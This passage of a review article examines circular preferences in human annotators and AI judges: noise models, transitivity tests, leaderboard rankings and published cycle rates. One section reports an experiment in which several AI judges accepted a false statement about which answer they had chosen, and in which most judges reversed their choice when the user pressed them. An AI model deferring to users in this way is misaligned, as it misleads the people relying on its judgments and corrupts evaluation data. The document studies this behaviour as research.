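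The test doesn't transfer directly to choices between two texts, because texts have no prices and annotators have no budget. A shopper's purchase shows that she preferred one basket to every other basket she could afford, so two purchases are enough to produce a contradiction, whereas an annotator's click shows only that she preferred one answer to one other. The assumption that more is better also has no obvious counterpart, since a longer or more detailed answer can be worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that some tests of language models treat the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the chosen basket, which stretches the theory beyond its original setting.

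Without budgets, the axiom only requires that forced choices contain no cycles. The counterpart of Afriat's theorem is then much simpler. Amidei cites a standard result that scores can reproduce a complete set of choices if and only if the choices are transitive, and each option's number of wins can then serve as its score.

Unlike the efficiency index, a count of cycles doesn't measure how serious a contradiction is. A cycle among three nearly identical answers counts as much as one among a good answer, a mediocre one and a dangerous one, although the first would hardly matter to a developer. Asking annotators how strongly they prefer each answer would help distinguish the two cases.

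## Telling noise and disagreement from real inconsistency

An annotator's choices can form a cycle because she clicked the wrong answer, her preferences changed between clicks, or she really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A all at once. In pooled data, a cycle can also come from people who are each consistent but disagree with one another. The remedy depends on the cause.

### Cycles from wrong clicks alone

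Suppose an annotator has a fixed order, A then B then C, and picks the wrong answer with probability *e* on every pair, independently each time. Her choices can form a cycle in two ways. If she gets only the comparison of A and C wrong, she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. The chance of this is *e*(1 − *e*)². If she gets only that comparison right, she chooses B over A, A over C and C over B, with a chance of *e*²(1 − *e*). Together:

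*chance of a cycle = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)*

At an error rate of 15%, someone with no circular preferences still produces about half as many cycles as random clicking would, so we can learn little from a raw cycle rate unless we also know the error rate.

A surplus of cycles in one direction can also come from noise. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, notes that some researchers have taken such a surplus as a sign of real intransitivity. But if a person has a fixed order and errs on 15% of comparisons, 10.8% of triples form a cycle in one direction and only 1.9% in the other, because the first takes one mistake and the second takes two. The surplus is therefore evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, which makes both directions equally likely, but not against a fixed order.

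Asking a person the same questions repeatedly helps separate noise from real inconsistency. If she has a fixed preference order and errs less than half the time, she will pick her preferred option more often than not, so her most frequent choices should be transitive. This condition is called weak stochastic transitivity, and psychologists have argued for more than 50 years about whether people's choices satisfy it.

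### Do people have circular preferences?

In 1969 Amos Tversky had eight students choose between five gambles, two at a time. Each student judged each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other questions in between so they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. Tversky took the gamble a student chose more often in each pair as the one they preferred, and reported that some students' preferences were circular.

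Twenty choices are too few to measure a weak preference reliably. Someone who picks A over C 55% of the time in the long run has about a one in four chance of picking C more often in 20 tries. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data with a more accurate statistical test and found that only one of the violations he reported was significant. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the reanalysis. In 2005 Myung and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Iverson and Falmagne. In their Bayesian comparison, Tversky's account did better than the alternatives they considered.

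Regenwetter and colleagues object that this comparison left out people whose preferences change. They give the example of a professor who meets students at one of three places, A, B or C, and always picks the nearer when offered two of them. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so the order of the places from nearest to farthest is ABC on one day, BCA on another and CAB on the third. Over many weeks she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her choices break weak stochastic transitivity, even though her order of preference is consistent on any given day.

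They propose testing for a different condition, the triangle inequality. Suppose the professor prefers A to B on 90% of days and B to C on 90% of days. The exceptions can take up at most 20% of days, so on at least 80% she has both preferences and must also prefer A to C. In general:

*p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1*

Here p(A,B) is the chance of choosing A over B. Any mix of consistent orders satisfies this condition if nobody makes mistakes. The professor's actual choices just satisfy it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The 70% cycle that training turns into equal scores fails, because 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1. Changing but consistent preferences can therefore produce an evenly balanced cycle of at most two thirds.

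Regenwetter and colleagues checked 107 sets of pooled choices, many from studies designed to find intransitivity. Twelve violated the condition, but only four of them significantly, about as many as would be expected by chance. They conclude that people's preferences appear generally transitive.

That claim is stronger than the test supports. Birnbaum gives examples in which consistent people fail the triangle inequality and inconsistent people pass it. The table shows two of these examples alongside the cases above.

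| Source of the choices | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, 15% error on every pair | 85% | 85% | 85% | Holds | Holds |
| Equal mix of ABC, BCA and CAB | 67% | 67% | 33% | Fails | Holds |
| The 70% cycle | 70% | 70% | 30% | Fails | Fails |
| Fixed order, errors of 10%, 10% and 30% | 90% | 90% | 70% | Holds | Fails |
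| Circular preferences two thirds of the time | 67% | 67% | 67% | Holds | Holds |

In the bottom row, a person has a circular preference a third of the time, the reverse circular preference another third, and the order ABC the remaining third. The two circles cancel out, so the percentages look normal.

The example with uneven errors is less worrying. A person with a fixed order breaks the triangle inequality only if her error rate on A and C exceeds the sum of her error rates on the other two pairs. This would be odd, since A and C are furthest apart in her order and should usually be the easiest pair to compare.

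Failing both tests on the same cycle is much stronger evidence of real inconsistency than failing either one. Random errors pull every percentage towards 50%, so if we observe a 70% cycle, the underlying preferences must form a cycle of at least 70%. No mix of consistent orders can produce that. The argument assumes that a person is equally likely to make a mistake whichever option she prefers.

### Separating errors from changes of mind

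Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed gambles to produce cycles of preference. Each gamble has three equally likely prizes, in pounds. One set is X (15, 15, 3), Y (10, 10, 10) and Z (27, 5, 5). If the gambles are played independently, X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. A hundred people made each choice twice. Some showed this cycle, but more showed the opposite one.

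In a reanalysis that allowed for errors, Birnbaum estimated that 11% of the preference patterns were cycles of the expected kind and 18% were cycles in the opposite direction. The evidence was statistically significant for four of the 11 sets of gambles.

Birnbaum then ran a longer experiment with 22 people, who faced each choice twice in each of 30 sessions. The analysis assumes that a person's real preferences can change between sessions but not within one, so it counts a changed answer within a session as an error. It then estimates the error rate from how often these changes occur, as in an ordinary repeat test.

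The repeats also make it possible to recognise a real cycle. At a 15% error rate, a person with a circular preference will show the same cycle twice in one session about 38% of the time, compared with only about 1.2% for a person with a fixed order.

Seven of the 22 people showed significant evidence of circular preferences at least part of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their real preferences changed during the study. For 21 of them, answers tended to differ more between sessions that were further apart. That counts against treating each choice as an independent draw from the same mix of preferences, as Regenwetter and colleagues' tests do. The main weakness of Birnbaum's method is that someone who remembers an accidental choice and repeats it will look as if she meant it.

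### Using response times

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) avoids assumptions about how errors are distributed by measuring how long people take to choose. It is well established that when one option is clearly better, people choose it more reliably and faster. A faster choice of A therefore suggests that the person favoured A more strongly at that moment.

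In their model, a person's preference is the average of these momentary leanings. Six slow choices of A could then count for less than four quick choices of B, so the option she chooses more often isn't always the one she prefers. But if she chose A more often than B within every possible time limit, her average leaning must favour A, however lopsided the noise. If the times establish a preference in this way for every pair in a cycle, noise can't explain the cycle.

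In two existing datasets of repeated choices between lotteries, the method revealed people's preferences in some of the cycles. Of those cycles, 19% in one dataset and 14% in the other were genuinely circular. The method couldn't classify the rest, because response times don't always settle which option someone prefers.

In many of the real cycles, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up a large part of that chance for a much larger prize, which took them back to the gamble they started with. An annotator might do something similar when comparing chatbot answers, accepting small losses of accuracy for small gains in clarity until the total loss of accuracy becomes obvious.

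Both lines of research suggest that some people have circular preferences some of the time, but that most cycles have other causes. Neither shows how common circular preferences are in the data used to align AI. Birnbaum used gambles designed to produce cycles, and choosing between lotteries is quite unlike choosing between two pages of advice.

The response-time method would also be hard to use on text. It requires the same person to make the same choice many times, and she would read faster each time as the answers became familiar. Xing still suggests studying response times to learn more from each comparison, since a click alone doesn't show whether the annotator found the choice easy.

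### How disagreement makes cycles

If three evaluators rank the same answers ABC, BCA and CAB, their majority preferences form a cycle: two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. These are the same percentages as in the example of the professor with three classrooms. No test of pooled percentages can distinguish three people who disagree from one person whose preferences change, so the dataset has to record who made each choice.

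Cycles like this are fairly rare among any three answers. If three evaluators each pick one of the six possible orders at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6%) produce a majority cycle. Liu and colleagues simulated random divisions of a large population among the six orders and got a similar figure, about 6%.

More answers mean more chances for a cycle. Thirty answers can be split into ten separate sets of three. If three evaluators rank all the answers at random, each set has an independent 5.6% chance of a cycle, so the chance of at least one is about 44%. With 150 answers, it is about 94%. The true figures are higher, because this calculation ignores cycles among answers from different sets. Liu and colleagues prove that, with at least three evaluators, the chance of no cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows.

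The result depends on how opinions vary. Assuming that evaluators rank answers at random implies that no answer is better than any other, which is unrealistic when some answers are wrong or unreadable. Liu and colleagues therefore also prove the result for a model in which better answers tend to rank higher. Each answer has a weight, and an evaluator ranks the answers by drawing them one at a time, with each remaining answer's chance of being drawn proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed limits however many answers there are, so a long list contains many answers of similar quality.

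Differences in quality can make cycles much rarer. Suppose the three answers have weights of 100, 10 and 1, so that evaluators prefer A to B, and B to C, at odds of ten to one. The chance that three evaluators produce a cycle then falls from 5.6% to about 0.007%. The theorem still holds for such unequal weights, but its constants depend on the limits and on the number of evaluators, so it doesn't give the number of answers at which cycles become likely.

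Both models also assume that evaluators form their rankings independently, with no shared pattern in how they disagree. Suppose instead that an odd number of evaluators differ only in how long they think an answer should be, and each prefers whichever answer is closer to her ideal length. The majority then always agrees with the evaluator whose ideal is in the middle, so its preferences are as consistent as hers and cannot form a cycle. Real disagreements probably fall between this case and random rankings.

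Even a near-certain cycle may be harmless if it involves only a few mediocre answers. More worryingly, Liu and colleagues show that, under the same assumptions, an answer that beats every other by a majority becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows, so a developer looking for the single best answer might not find one. With three evaluators, the chance that such an answer exists is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so four times as many answers would halve it.

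### Where annotators' disagreement comes from

A rate of agreement doesn't show why annotators disagree. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, examined whether disagreement comes from the items, the annotators or the form of the question. They had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, with two students per pair. Each student rated each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two or said that neither was better. The same people therefore judged the same answers in both forms, unlike in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

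| Judgements compared | Same result | Opposite preferences |
|---|---|---|
| One student's ratings and her own choices | 60% | 12% |
| Two students' choices | 59% | 19% |
| Two students' ratings, converted into choices | 54% | 14% |

In the remaining cases, only one of the two judgements was a tie. A student's choices matched her own ratings about as often as they matched another student's choices, but they contradicted her ratings outright less often than they contradicted the other student's choices. The form of the question clearly matters, but the students never repeated a judgement in the same form, so some of the 12% could be ordinary slips.

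Few pairs caused strong disagreement in both forms. Disagreement about a pair in one form correlated at only 0.2 with disagreement about it in the other, and the most disputed pairs in each form overlapped by 25%. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the task and the annotators than on the items.

That may underestimate how much the items contributed to the disagreement. With only two students per pair, a single slip could make an easy item look disputed, which would weaken the correlation even if some items were much harder than others. The 25% overlap is well above the roughly 11 to 15% that chance would produce. The instructions left "quality" undefined by design, which probably added to the disagreement, since one student could reward helpfulness while the other penalised risk.

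### Testing votes about language models

Tests of weak stochastic transitivity usually assume that it holds and look for evidence against it. If they find none, the choices may be transitive, or there may be too few of them to tell. The test in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead assumes that transitivity fails, so a significant result is evidence that it holds.

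To apply it to three items, take the percentages around the circle, that is, A over B, B over C, and C over A. If all three are above 50%, or all three are below, the majorities form a cycle. Showing that the items are transitive therefore takes convincing evidence that at least one percentage is above 50% and at least one is below. For a pair with *n* comparisons and an observed share *p*, Toyoda measures the evidence that the true share is not 50% as follows:

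*evidence = 2n × [p log(2p) + (1 − p) log(2(1 − p))]*

We add up the evidence from the percentages above 50%, do the same for those below, and keep the smaller total. With more than three items, we do this for every triple and keep the lowest result. If the final value is above 4.23, the data support transitivity at the 5% significance level.

Suppose people compare each pair 100 times and choose A over B, B over C and A over C 70 times each. Each pair then provides 16.5 units of evidence. A beats B and B beats C more than 50% of the time, so the total above 50% is 32.9. C beats A only 30% of the time, so the total below 50% is 16.5. Both totals pass the threshold, so the test supports transitivity. If the three rates were 55% instead of 70%, the smaller total would be only 1.0, and reaching the threshold would take about 420 comparisons per pair.

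Since every triple has to pass, adding items doesn't increase the risk of wrongly declaring the data transitive. Toyoda confirmed this in simulations with up to 15 items, but did not apply the test to real votes about language models. The test requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, which public leaderboards don't provide. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analysed, only 74 of the 496 pairs among 32 models had at least 100 votes, excluding ties.

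Other work on these votes gives weaker evidence. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) identifies three early open models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, chatglm-6b and gpt4all-13b-snoozy, whose observed win percentages break weak stochastic transitivity. But a set of 20 models contains 1,140 triples, so a search could easily turn up a cycle by chance. One model in these data still beat all the others.

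The small but significant cyclic component that Xing found was a departure from Bradley–Terry, a much stricter condition. It remained significant with a minimum of 50 or 200 votes per pair, and it was largest for coding prompts. Xing suspects that voters pay less attention to some differences than to others, but acknowledges that the data don't establish this.

Similarity between models is another possible cause. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds in 1.8 million Arena votes that contests between versions of the same model are 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts. These versions differ in only a few details, so voters can concentrate on those. Correcting for this barely changes the order of the leaderboard. The scores misjudge how often one model beats another, but this can happen even if every voter is consistent.

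Uneven errors could also explain some of the violations of strong stochastic transitivity that Chawla and colleagues found in language models' own choices. The person in the table violates it even though her order of preference never changes, because she chooses A over C 70% of the time and the condition requires at least 90%.

### Which data separate which causes

A statistical test can find a cause only if the data would look different without it.

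| Data collected | What researchers can separate |
|---|---|
| One click per pair, two answers per prompt | None of the causes |
| The same person judges a pair twice in one session | Slips from settled preferences |
| She judges it again weeks later | Slips from changes of mind |
| Several people each judge the same pair twice | Slips from disagreement between people |
| One person judges all three pairs among three answers, twice in one session | Circular preferences from slips |
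| Many people judge all three pairs, with no record of who judged what | Disagreement from circular preferences, but only if the cycle is stronger than any mix of consistent orders could produce |

More sophisticated statistics can't make up for missing comparisons. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove that their tests can't detect cyclic preferences if the compared pairs never form a closed loop. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, show that a few comparisons per pair are enough to test the Bradley–Terry model when there are many items. With *n* items and *k* comparisons of every pair, the smallest departure from the model that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*nk*). That helps with leaderboards, where the same models are compared repeatedly, but not with a dataset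 that has only two answers to each prompt.

Researchers could test for circular preferences using 1,000 triples of chatbot answers, with the same person judging each pair in a triple twice in one session. If everyone had a fixed ranking of the answers but made errors in 15% of judgments, about 12 triples would show the same cycle both times. If 5% of the triples involved truly circular preferences, about 30 would at the same error rate.

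Random clicking would also produce about 31 repeated cycles, so the researchers would have to check how often people changed individual answers. Someone clicking at random changes about half of them, while someone with settled preferences, circular or not, changes about a quarter if 15% of their answers are errors. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would show whether any circular preferences last.

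## AI judges as evaluators

Testing people for circular preferences takes thousands of comparisons, and people get tired, remember their answers and drop out. AI judges make such tests cheap. Developers adopted them because human evaluation is expensive and hard to scale, as Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) note in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Developers now also use AI judges to produce training data. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) names Kimi K2 and Nemotron 3 as models whose developers relied on AI judges' choices between pairs of answers.

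An AI judge normally starts each call with no memory of the last one, so researchers can ask it the same question as often as they like. One test described below required about 420,000 choices per model. A person making two choices a minute would need 3,500 hours to do the same.

Repeating a question reveals less about an AI judge than about a person. A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks words, and at a temperature of zero a judge nearly always repeats its answer. Researchers therefore change something that shouldn't affect the answer and check whether it does.

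### Swaps, negations and cycles

*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines three checks. The first swaps the order of the two answers in the prompt, because many models favour an answer for its position. The second asks which answer is worse instead of which is better, since a judge that picks A as the better answer should pick B as the worse one. The third tests for cycles among sets of five answers. The table shows how five language models of the time did when they judged which of two summaries was better organised.

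| Judge | Same choice after a swap | Opposite choice after negation | Sets of five with no cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59.9% | 51.2% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1% | 48.9% | 91.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.5% | 65.8% | 82.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.1% | 78.2% | 94.8% |
| Deepseek-chat-v2 | 72.8% | 84.9% | 93.1% |
| Coin-tossing | 50% | 50% | 12% |

Mistral-7B did little better than chance on the swap and negation tests but produced hardly any cycles. Position bias can produce this pattern. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer it sees. If researchers show every pair in the order of a fixed list, the judge's choices follow that order and never form a cycle. If they shuffle each pair, its choices are random and a quarter of all triples are cyclic. If they show both orders and count a changed answer as a tie, every pair is a tie. A low cycle rate is therefore weak evidence of coherent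 preferences unless the judge also passes the swap test.

Jahan and colleagues used a weak version of the swap test. They swapped the answers and checked how often three AI judges still agreed with human choices. Agreement changed by no more than two percentage points, but the judges could have reversed many individual choices if about as many switched to the human choice as switched away from it.

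Liu, Guo and colleagues tested ten models on three tasks, with and without asking the judge to reason in writing before it chose. With written reasoning, the share of sets containing a cycle rose in 29 of the 30 cases and stayed level in the other. The researchers suspect that written reasoning lets the judge's standard vary from one comparison to the next.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) adapted the price experiments with gambles in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a description of what someone wanted in a flight, apartment or hotel, and asked about money in two ways. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and both cost $250. The first is the better deal by $100, so if asked how far the second flight's price must fall to make the two equally attractive, the model should answer $100.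 The two kinds of answer often disagreed, and by large amounts. Asking many times averages out random variation, but it can't remove a lasting disagreement between two forms of a question.

A judge whose choices contain few cycles can still give unstable rankings. Pokharel and colleagues had three models compare homeless households competing for housing aid and, separately, emergency patients waiting for treatment. Llama's choices had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next.

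Counting cycles can exaggerate a single odd choice, as when choosing D over A turned two of four triples into cycles. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) instead counts the fewest choices that would have to be reversed to make the order consistent, which is one in that example. It also reports that small changes to a prompt affect how reproducible a model's choices are.

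### Rankings that depend on the baseline

The AlpacaEval benchmark ranks language models by how often an AI judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model. This saves comparisons, but it assumes that the choice of baseline doesn't matter. Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested this assumption with 20 models and two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They showed the judges every pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results.

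The first measure is the share of instructions on which the judge's choices among three models' answers form a cycle. It doesn't reflect how serious each contradiction is. If a judge is certain that A beats B and B beats C, the measure counts a cycle whether the judge gives A a 49% chance against C or no chance. The second measure captures this difference. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to predict the judge's percentage for each pair from its percentages for the other two, then averages the gaps between the predicted and actual percentages. The average is zero when the judge's percentages fit the model perfectly.

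| Gaps in quality between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles | GPT-4-Turbo, second measure | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | 3.98% | 0.112 | 21.4% |
| Large, then small | 5.96% | 0.134 | 22.5% |
| Small, then large | 3.98% | 0.122 | 22.9% |
| Both small | 8.45% | 0.143 | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles twice as often when all three models were closely matched. Each row covers only one set of three models, but the same pattern appeared across all possible sets from the 20 models. GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rate was near the 25% expected from random choices, whichever models it judged. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three choices changed when the answers swapped positions.

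Averaging the judge's preferences over both orders of each pair gave GPT-4-Turbo 17% to 44% fewer cycles than showing each pair in a random order. It gave GPT-3.5-Turbo slightly more cycles, probably because that judge's opposite answers average out near 50%, where a tiny difference decides the winner. Some of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles involved three choices that all stayed the same when the order was swapped, so position bias wasn't the only cause of cycles. Letting the judge declare ties increased both position bias and cycles.

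The researchers then used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only four models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings, and two rankings matched in 61% of positions on average.

When the researchers averaged over instructions, no three models formed a cycle, but the win rates were still slightly inconsistent. In one example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should then also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Gaps of this size are enough to change the order of neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

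Even a perfectly coherent judge can produce rankings that depend on the baseline. Suppose model X is good at code and poor at prose, and model Y is the reverse. Against a baseline that is average at code and very poor at prose, X wins on both and Y wins only on prose. If the baseline's abilities are reversed, Y ranks higher. Comparing every model with every other avoids relying on a single baseline. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues did this and fitted Bradley–Terry scores, the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, after a correction for answer length.

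### Why published cycle rates range from 1% to 68%

Published cycle rates for AI judges vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. Jahan and colleagues count cyclic sets of three answers to a question. Liu, Zhang and colleagues count sets of four that contain at least one cycle. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. They report both the share of cyclic triples and the share of documents with any cycle. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) count the answers that belong to any cycle. The last column of the table gives the rates in a common unit where possible.

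| Study | What the rate counts | Published rate | Approximate share of all triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | Triples, apart from those classed as "not testable" | 4.7–15.3% | 1.6–5.7% |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | Sets of four answers with a cycle | 5–9% | 1.3–4.5% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Triples | 0.8–4.1% | 0.8–4.1% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Documents with a cycle | 33–50% | 0.8–4.1% |
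| Yu and colleagues | Answers in a circular chain | 68% | Not convertible |

Gupta and Kumar report the share of triples that form a cycle and the share of documents with at least one cycle, both calculated from the same choices. Each document has eight summaries, which form 56 triples, so a low cycle rate can still affect many documents. For Llama-3.1-70B, 0.8% of triples were cycles. If these fell at random, about 36% of documents would have at least one, and 33% did. Gupta and Kumar warn that a low average can hide unreliable documents, but for this judge the high document rate is mostly a result of the number of triples per document.

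Their warning fits Mistral-Small better. At its rate of 4.1%, randomly scattered cycles would affect about 90% of documents, but only half had any. In the worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic, more than the 14 expected from random choices and close to the maximum of 20. Some of this clustering may come from single odd choices that each created several cycles. These figures are from judgments of how well organised the summaries were. For fluency, up to 66.7% of documents had a cycle, probably because nearly all the summaries were fluent and the judges had little basis for choosing between them.

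Liu, Zhang and colleagues found cycles in 5–9% of sets of four answers. If there are no ties, each set with a cycle has one or two cyclic triples out of four, so about 1.3–4.5% of all triples are cyclic.

Jahan and colleagues' cycle rates need a different correction. If a judge compares A with B, then B with C, and picks B both times, its choice between A and C cannot create a cycle, so they class the triple as "not testable". But the triple is transitive, and leaving such triples out of the total makes cycles look more common. For a judge that chooses at random, the rate would double from 25% to 50%. If Jahan and colleagues did leave them out, and B is equally likely to be the best, middle or worst answer, their rates of 4.7–15.3% would fall to about 1.6–5.7%.

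The 68% that Yu and colleagues report for the judge Qwen2.5-Max depends on how they treat order swaps. When swapping the order of two answers changes the judge's choice, they record a tie and link the answers in both directions. They then look for groups of three or more answers in which the links lead from any answer to any other, ignoring groups where everything is tied. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers from best to worst and chooses correctly except between neighbours, where its choice flips with the order. It has no ordinary cycles, and 15 of its 21 choices stay the same when the order is swapped. But the ties link all seven answers into one group, so its rate is 100%.

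Liu, Zhang and colleagues instead drop ties, so a judge can lower its cycle rate by declaring more ties. They tried four prompts with the judge Qwen3-32B. The prompt with the fewest cycles (2.3% of sets) also had the lowest accuracy, at 76.8%, while the one with the most (6.7%) had the highest, at 85.7%. They attribute this pattern to cautious prompts, which produce more ties. With only four prompts, the pattern could be a coincidence.

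The first three studies found broadly similar rates of cycles, at about 1–6% of triples. Stronger judges still produce cycles. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 had them in 5.0% of sets and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 8.2%. Published rates lag behind model releases, however, and OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.2.

Researchers disagree about whether the remaining cycles are random errors. Liu, Zhang and colleagues treat them that way, but Chawla and colleagues' results on models' own preferences count against this. Some of the cycles that Xu, Ruis and colleagues found also look systematic, because they persisted through both the order swap and repeated calls at a temperature of zero.

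### Telling a judge that it chose the other answer

Wu secretly swapped the answers that human annotators had chosen, and also ran a related test on 15 AI judges. Each judge compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. The experimenter then thanked the judge for preferring the answer it had rejected, and asked what made that answer stronger.

Nine judges accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In one pilot example, DeepSeek-V3 first called an answer vague and repetitive, then praised the same answer as focused and clear. Judges were more likely to accept the false statement when their original preference was weak.

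Wu repeated the test with judges that had given only a letter in their first reply, without reasons. Four of the 15 became significantly more likely to accept the false statement, and one became less likely. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose the most, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu's abstract describes a surge "from near-zero to over 50%", which is true of DeepSeek-R1 but not of the judges as a group. Six judges corrected the experimenter almost every time, whether or not their first reply had included reasons.

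Wu concludes that some judges only compare the statement with their earlier text, while others go back to the answers. But even the shortest first reply showed which answer the judge had picked, so a judge could notice the mistake without remembering its choice. Some judges may have noticed it and deferred to the user anyway. In another part of the experiment, which supports this reading, the experimenter described the choice correctly but pressed the judge to change it, and the median judge gave in 91.4% of the time.

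As with the human experiment, these percentages aren't error rates for preference data, because a developer usually asks an AI judge once and doesn't argue with it. They matter more when a judge sees another opinion before answering, such as when several judges discuss a case or a user has already said which reply they liked.

### Changing one thing step by step

In cycle tests, researchers usually don't know which of two options a judge ought to prefer. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) made part of the answer known in advance by using sets of seven outcomes, which they call ladders. Each ladder contains an outcome, such as "A human is happy for ten minutes", with three weaker and three stronger versions of it. In this example, they range from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of the person's life. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the ladders, human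 reviewers marked 35 for revision, and GPT-5.5 checked them all. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

The test examines the models' own values, not their judgements of chatbot answers. Models first chose between two steps of the same ladder and picked the better one 97.3% of the time. They then compared each step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, with the order reversed half the time. If more happiness is better, increasing the amount of happiness should never make a model less likely to choose it over a fixed alternative. Across 16 model configurations, this held for only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences.

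*Incoherent Values?*, a summary from the researchers' lab, MINT, gives an example in which GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between a human's happiness and saving one alligator from death. The model became less likely to choose the human's happiness at two points where that happiness increased, including the last step to the most intense happiness.

A sequence can fail without the model's preferences being circular, so the 59.5% pass rate doesn't mean that the other 40% were circular. For example, a fall from 90% to 80% breaks the rule, but the model still prefers the ladder option. One changed answer in 20 is enough to fail a sequence. The closest-fitting sequence that never falls explained 93% of the variation on average, so most of the dips were probably small.

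A model can also satisfy the rule perfectly by ignoring the steps, for example by always saving the alligator. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its average choices barely changed from step to step, and it showed a significant trend in only 58% of sequences, the lowest share of any configuration. It may also have benefited from having written the ladders. The GLM-4.5 base model, which was trained only to predict text, scored 10.1%. The researchers read its preferences from the exact probabilities it gave each option, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure.

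Switching on reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 by 17 to 33 percentage points. Size mattered less, since the full model scored lower than the Mini version both with and without reasoning. But reasoning lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds a clearer link with ability. Across 20 models choosing between items from Quora, more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences (a correlation of −0.67). Position bias explains some of this correlation. Without the most biased models, it weakened to −0.60 on the Quora items and to a non-significant −0.25 on a second dataset, GDPval.

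A ladder could also test AI judges, or people. A developer could take one chatbot answer, make versions with no factual errors, one error, two errors and so on, and have the judge compare each with the same rival answer. The developer wouldn't need to know whether the original or the rival is better, only that adding an error shouldn't help. A judge that favours the version with more errors is clearly wrong, whereas an ordinary cycle test can reveal a contradiction but not which choice was wrong.

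### Consistent judges that disagree with people

A judge can pass all these tests and still judge quality poorly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only weakly with the average score from nine people, at 0.275 and 0.340 respectively. LLaMA-3-8B also scored answers too high, by 23 points on average.

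These judges were weak, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, which is far weaker than any current chatbot. Disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain the judges' poor results, because the average correlation between any two raters was 0.967. Annotators who compare good chatbot answers rarely agree so closely.

Jahan and colleagues' results also show, with stronger judges, that a low cycle rate doesn't guarantee agreement with people. Gemini-2.5's cycle rate was more than three times GPT-4o's, yet Gemini-2.5 matched human choices 68.3% of the time and GPT-4o 69.4%. If GPT-4o had a fixed ranking and erred equally often on every pair, its cycle rate of 4.7% would imply an error rate of about 5%, because errors at rate *e* produce cycles at rate *e*(1 − *e*). But it disagreed with the human choices about 31% of the time. Those choices contain mistakes too, so GPT-4o's errors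 don't account for all of the disagreement.

Making an AI judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it agree much more with people. When Yu and colleagues removed circular judgements from a judge's training data, the share of answers in circular chains fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, but the judge's agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

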